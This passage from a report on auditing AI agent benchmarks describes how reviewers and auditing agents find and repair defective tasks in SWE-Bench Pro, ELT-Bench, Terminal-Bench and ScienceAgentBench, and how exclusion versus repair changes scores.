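Even the author's intention may not be a single thing. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume that a software system has one true oracle, because engineers and users can differ about what it should do. The same problem can arise in benchmarks. If a scientist chose a threshold for one dataset and a ScienceAgentBench annotator copied it without knowing why, the reference solution is evidence of what the scientist did but not of what the annotator meant to test. Reading the files more closely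 won't settle what the task should measure, so someone has to decide.

### When the artifacts agree and are wrong

An auditor needs outside knowledge to find a mistake that all the artifacts share, such as the wrong building in MMMU-Pro's answer key. Barr and colleagues describe people as the final source of oracle information when automated methods fall short, because people know unwritten expectations, norms and facts about the field. So although the benchmark's artifacts come first in an audit, an expert may have to overrule them.

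Experts make mistakes too. Barr and colleagues cite a study of Daikon, a tool that observes a program's runs and proposes rules that the program seems to obey. When people reviewed the rules Daikon proposed for a set of Java programs, they misclassified half of the incorrect ones. An expert's verdict is therefore more useful if the expert cites something that others can check, such as a database entry, a published standard or a calculation.

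An agent's answer can lead the auditor to that evidence. GPT-5's formula for pairs of whole numbers gave a reason to doubt the reference answer, but a line of arithmetic proves that the reference answer is incomplete by showing that the pair (9, 2) also works. The finding passes the deletion test because the arithmetic holds without GPT-5's answer.

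## How do working audits order the evidence and repair tasks?

An auditor can more easily prioritize the benchmark's artifacts by reading them before anything an agent produced. OpenAI built this order into its 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents add features to real software projects.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

The public part of SWE-Bench Pro contains 731 tasks. Leading models' pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI had recommended it as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The audit began with an automated filter that read each task's instruction, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. The filter covered every task, whereas OpenAI's earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified had examined only tasks that a model often failed.

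OpenAI then ran two parallel reviews of the 286 tasks. In the first, AI agents built on Codex investigated each task several times, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In this review, 200 tasks were judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five experienced software engineers examined each task and marked 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

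Each engineer first judged the task from its instruction, tests and reference solution, and only then read the filter's analysis or the transcript of a model's attempt. The engineers had to base their labels on concrete evidence, and they passed disagreements and doubtful cases on for further review.

This order makes it harder for an agent's plausible excuses to sway the verdict. But it doesn't protect against hindsight from the reference solution, because the engineers could read the solution alongside the instruction.

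The order also applied only to the verdicts. The filter had already used models' attempts to choose the 286 tasks that the engineers reviewed. Reviewing some unflagged tasks as well would have shown roughly how many defects the filter missed. If a tenth of the other 445 tasks were broken, the number of broken tasks would rise from the engineers' 249 to about 294, or 40% of the benchmark.

The investigating agents could run the tests and search the project's code, which helped them separate ordinary ambiguity from missing requirements. Suppose an instruction asks for a function that rejects negative prices but doesn't specify the type of error. If every similar function in the project raises the same type, a developer can find the answer there. But if the hidden tests call the function by a name that appears nowhere in the instruction or the project, a developer can't find it by searching.

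OpenAI mentions this access only for the agents. If the engineers worked mainly from the instruction, tests and reference solution, they may have counted some requirements as missing when the code would have settled them. That could explain part of the difference between 249 and 200. OpenAI instead considers the agents' labels conservative, partly because the engineers more often found several faults in one task.

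The engineers' fault categories overlapped with the agent review's in 74% of cases. This is weaker than 74% agreement between independent reviewers, because the engineers could read the filter's analysis before they finished and could choose several labels. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. This was the fault engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), compared with 4.1% (about 30) in the agent review.

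Other audits of the same 731 tasks had similar results. Wang and colleagues report that ABA's static audit found major issues in 85 tasks and only minor ones in another 142, or 31% of the tasks in total. A separate audit, included in the LessWrong forum discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. That estimate covers ambiguity and narrow tests, so it should be lower than one that also includes tests that accept incomplete work. Similar totals don't show that the audits flagged the same tasks. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after its own audit.

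### Comparing the parts of a task

*AgentSuite* (Suh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents COBA, an automated audit for benchmarks of tool-using agents. COBA uses fixed rules and review by a language model to look for mismatches among the user's request, the tools and environment, the expected answer or actions, and the scoring rules.

An invented example shows why both are useful. A user asks for the cheapest flight, the booking tool lists flights at $90 and $110, and the expected action is to book the $110 flight. A fixed rule can compare the prices and report the conflict. But if the $90 flight has a $30 baggage fee, someone has to decide whether "cheapest" includes the fee, and a rule that compares only ticket prices would not detect that ambiguity.

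COBA's comparisons do not include agents' programs. Suh and colleagues report that COBA closely matches expert reviewers on widely used benchmarks and finds problems that people struggle to notice. They used the experts to evaluate COBA, whereas OpenAI's engineers judged the individual tasks. Tu and colleagues describe COBA as a way to filter out flawed tasks, while BenchGuard also proposes repairs.

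### Starting from the agent's failures

*ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) started from an agent's output instead. It audited ELT-Bench, in which agents extract data from several sources, load it into a data warehouse and transform it into new tables. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 46 of the 203 required tables correctly. The audit covered the 81 tasks in which the agent produced tables but got at least one column wrong. These tasks had 660 failed columns in total.

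For each failed column, another agent, using Claude Opus 4.5, read the column's description, the first agent's database query and the expected values. It then wrote and ran alternative queries to find one that reproduced the expected values exactly. It found one for 630 of the columns.

Such a query shows how the author could have obtained the expected values, but a person still has to judge whether the description supports it. A data engineer checked all the diagnoses and assigned each column a cause.

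| Cause of the failure | Columns | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The agent made a mistake | 442 | None |
| The evaluator rejected an equivalent answer | 156 | Widen the evaluator |
| The description was ambiguous | 32 | None, to keep the ambiguity |
| No reasonable query gave the expected values | 30 | Remove the column |

Three annotators classified a sample of 50 columns and agreed closely on whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault (kappa = 0.85). But they all read the same diagnostic reports, so they could have agreed on a mistaken explanation.

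Counting by task instead of by column also makes the benchmark look worse. The benchmark was at fault for 33% of the failed columns, but 67 of the 81 tasks (82.7%) contained at least one such column. In 55 of those 67 tasks, the agent also made mistakes.

Zanoli and colleagues tested their repairs more carefully than their diagnoses. Three engineers compared the agent's values with the expected ones for a sample of columns, without knowing how either version of the evaluator had scored them. The sample included 20 columns that only the new evaluator accepted, and the engineers judged all 20 equivalent by majority vote. In one equivalent answer, the agent reported a country's growth rate as 0.0441, while the expected value was 4.41%.

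The 30 columns without a matching query were harder to repair. One was supposed to mark posts by "the most influential user", but its values fit only users with a reputation score of exactly 995, who ranked 306th. The auditing agent proposed new expected values for all 30. Three data engineers then wrote their own queries without seeing the proposals or the original values. On average, two engineers agreed on 57.8% of the columns, and an engineer agreed with the auditing agent on 36.7%. Zanoli and colleagues removed the columns because they couldn't establish a correct answer.

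### An order for a new audit

These designs suggest an order for a new audit. Evidence supports some of the steps, but the order as a whole is an inference, because none of these audits compared it with another order.

| Step | What the auditor does | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Instruction alone | Writes down the requirements and every plausible reading | Reasonable, but untested on benchmarks |
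| 2. Evaluator | Compares each check with the instruction, then runs the reference solution and an empty submission | Evidence for running the solution; the rest is reasonable |
| 3. Reference solution | Lists the choices that the instruction leaves open | Good evidence |
| 4. Agents' programs | Looks for other readings in programs from several model families | Mixed evidence for programs; using several families is only reasonable |
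| 5. Human adjudication | Decides whether each defect is real and how to repair it | Good evidence |

The argument for reading the instruction alone first is based on the curse of knowledge. Reading the evaluator next shows the auditor what affects the score before they get used to the author's method. Both ideas are sensible, but OpenAI's procedure doesn't test them because its engineers had all three artifacts from the start.

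Buchanan and colleagues' Terminal-Bench audit directly supports running the reference solution. In a pilot, an auditing agent did not reliably notice tasks that had broken after release. Cheaper auditing models disagreed about which tasks had this problem, with kappas from 0.21 to 0.41. Every such defect broke the reference solution, so running it exposed them regardless of how the models labeled the tasks. The auditor can run the solution at this step without reading it.

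The best evidence for comparing the reference solution with the instruction comes from BenchGuard's static audit of BIXBench, where the five models together found most of the known issues. Agents' full programs helped on ScienceAgentBench, but short summaries added almost nothing on BIXBench. Programs from several model families should reveal more interpretations of the task than programs from one, though different models often make the same mistakes.

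The value of human adjudication is clearest where people also checked tasks that the tool had passed. Buchanan and colleagues audited 34 tasks from a draft of Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from many benchmarks. The tool flagged 14 tasks, and the benchmark's team confirmed 12 of them. The team also reviewed the other 20 and found defects that the tool had missed, including a wrong reference answer and a question with two plausible correct answers.

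An auditor should write down a provisional verdict before opening the agents' programs. If the verdict changes afterwards, anyone can see which evidence changed it and check that the finding still stands without the program.

### What an audit costs

Reading the artifacts with a model is cheap. BenchGuard's five-model audit of 50 tasks cost $14.38, or 29 cents per task. ABA's static audit averaged about 60 cents per task, ranging from 40 cents on the image questions of MMMU-Pro to 80 cents on OSWorld-Verified, where agents operate a desktop computer. Wang and colleagues estimate that auditing a 500-task benchmark costs $200 to $400.

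Collecting agents' programs can cost more than the audit. Zanoli and colleagues paid $343 for one agent to attempt the 100 tasks in ELT-Bench, which took more than two days. At that rate, using three model families could cost about $1,000. Auditors can avoid the expense if the benchmark has a public archive of attempts. For a new benchmark, they might collect programs only for tasks that remain in doubt after the first three steps.

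Human review is probably the largest cost. OpenAI's campaign required 286 × 5 = 1,430 individual reviews. If each took half an hour at $50 an hour (both figures are invented), they would cost $35,750. Screening all 731 tasks with ABA, at 60 cents per task, would cost about $440. It therefore makes sense to have models screen the whole benchmark and people review only the disputed tasks and a small sample of those that look sound.

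### Choosing a repair

Once people agree that a task is defective, they can clarify the instruction, change the evaluator, correct the reference solution or drop the task. Each repair changes what the task measures, as the gene-length task shows.

| Repair | Change to the task | What a pass would then show |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify the instruction | Tell agents to use only genes with non-zero expression | The agent can apply a stated filter and compute the correlation |
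| Widen the evaluator | Accept both 1.00 and −0.33 | The agent can compute the correlation for either set of genes |
| Correct the solution | Remove the filter and expect −0.33 | The agent can compute the correlation and kept the silent genes |
| Drop the task | Remove it from the benchmark | Nothing, and the benchmark covers less biology |

Correcting the solution would be a poor repair here, because agents that drop the silent genes would then fail for an equally defensible choice. Correction suits solutions that are wrong under every reading.

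Loosening an evaluator can let mistakes through. Treating 0.0441 and 4.41 as the same growth rate is fair when the description doesn't specify the format, but an evaluator that ignored every factor of 100 would also accept an agent that had confused cents with dollars. Tests that already accept too much need a stricter evaluator.

Zanoli and colleagues chose to keep the 32 ambiguous columns because they think agents should be able to handle uncertainty. One column is for the number of matches a football team won in "the 2010 season", which could mean 2009/10, 2010/11 or the calendar year. The evaluator accepts only 2010/11. Unless other files show which season is meant or the agent can ask, passing this column depends partly on a guess.

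Audits can usually repair a flawed task instead of dropping it. *ScienceCUA* (2026) describes repairs to ScienceBoard, a benchmark for agents that operate scientific software. Its creators revised 37 tasks and removed only one, leaving 168. They clarified 15 instructions, corrected the task or answer in 12 cases and relaxed 10 evaluators.

An auditor's label for a defect doesn't determine its repair. In *D3-Gym*, Moussa, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced ScienceAgentBench-Verified, which repairs the 12 tasks with confirmed defects. They revised the instructions for nine tasks and updated the reference program or its results for the other three. In four of the 12, they changed a different artifact from the one BenchGuard had labeled as defective.

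For instance, BenchGuard flagged the evaluator in task 12 for checking drug names instead of SMILES strings and the solution in task 9 for confusing *r* with *R*², but both repairs changed the instruction.

Because repairs can change a task's meaning, Tu and colleagues recommend that a person approve each one. Buchanan and colleagues let agents propose changes but not apply them, and they rerun the reference solution on the repaired task. Some earlier proposals from Terminal-Bench users had treated only a symptom, for example by loosening a text pattern in a test. If a repair makes a task easier or harder, the maintainers record the change and don't adjust the task to restore its old pass rate.

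### Excluding tasks or repairing them

Excluding flagged tasks is quicker than repairing them, because researchers can recompute scores from existing results. If an agent's overall pass rate is *p*, the flagged tasks are a share *f* of the benchmark, and the agent passes a share *q* of them, its score after exclusion is:

(*p* − *fq*) / (1 − *f*)

This is higher than *p* whenever *q* is lower than *p*, so the score rises if the agent did worse than usual on the flagged tasks, whether they were broken or just hard.

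Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, including five of the 20 that an auditor flags. Excluding the flagged tasks raises its score from 60% to 55/80, or 68.75%. If the auditor repairs them instead, the effect on the score depends on what was wrong with them.

| What was true of the 20 flagged tasks | Passes among them after repair | Score after repair | Score after exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
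| The tests rejected valid work | 12 | 67% | 68.75% |
| The tasks were sound but hard | 5 | 60% | 68.75% |
| The tests accepted wrong work | 2 | 57% | 68.75% |

Wang and colleagues excluded flagged tasks from five benchmarks with public per-task results: DABstep, Terminal-Bench 2, and the Pro, Verified and Multilingual versions of SWE-bench. The average score rose on all five. It rose most on DABstep, a data-analysis benchmark, where excluding tasks with major or minor findings raised it by nearly 13 percentage points. On Terminal-Bench 2, the same rule moved one leading submission up seven places and another down seven.

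As the formula shows, these increases could come from removing defective tasks or hard ones.

The repairs to ScienceAgentBench changed scores less, and in both directions. The success rate of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rose 1.7 points, from 6.5% to 8.2%. The rate for a fine-tuned version fell 1.9 points, from 43.1% to 41.2%. Tu and colleagues interpret the fall as the loss of undeserved credit.

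The two changes are in different measures, however. The fall is in the share of programs that run properly when the model has three attempts, while every success rate in the same comparison rose by 0.3 to 2.0 points. A change of 1.9 points on 102 tasks is only about two tasks, which could be ordinary variation between runs. The result is therefore weak evidence that the repairs removed false passes.

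Terminal-Bench 2.1 provides stronger evidence that repairs can lower scores as well as raise them. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on the old and new versions. Most agents improved, but the two weakest lost accuracy, and some tasks became harder because the repairs removed undeserved passes. Five tasks went from pass rates of at most 15% to more than 50% after repairs focused on the evaluator. These five accounted for about 63% of the total change on the repaired tasks.

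The 19 results roughly follow a straight line:

new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score

An agent that scored 60% on the old version would thus be expected to gain 4.5 points and score 64.5% on the new one. ABA's exclusions raised the average on Terminal-Bench 2 by 9.6%, apparently also in percentage points. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different agents and flagged different tasks, but ABA's larger gain is consistent with exclusion removing some hard tasks along with the broken ones.

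The ranking of the 19 agents barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958, although some agents moved by up to three places. Repairs can also erase a difference between agents. On ELT-Bench, the first agent had produced 46 correct tables and a second agent built on the same Claude model had produced 41, but both reached 66 after the repairs. For the first agent, widening the evaluator alone added 15 correct tables, and removing the 30 columns alone added four. Together, the two repairs added 20, because one table needed both.

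Repaired tasks require new runs, and scores from the old version are not directly comparable with the new ones. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaner subset. The second score takes little extra work because it can use existing runs. If the leaderboard also lists the excluded tasks and explains why each was excluded, readers can check whether a higher score comes from removing broken tasks or hard ones.
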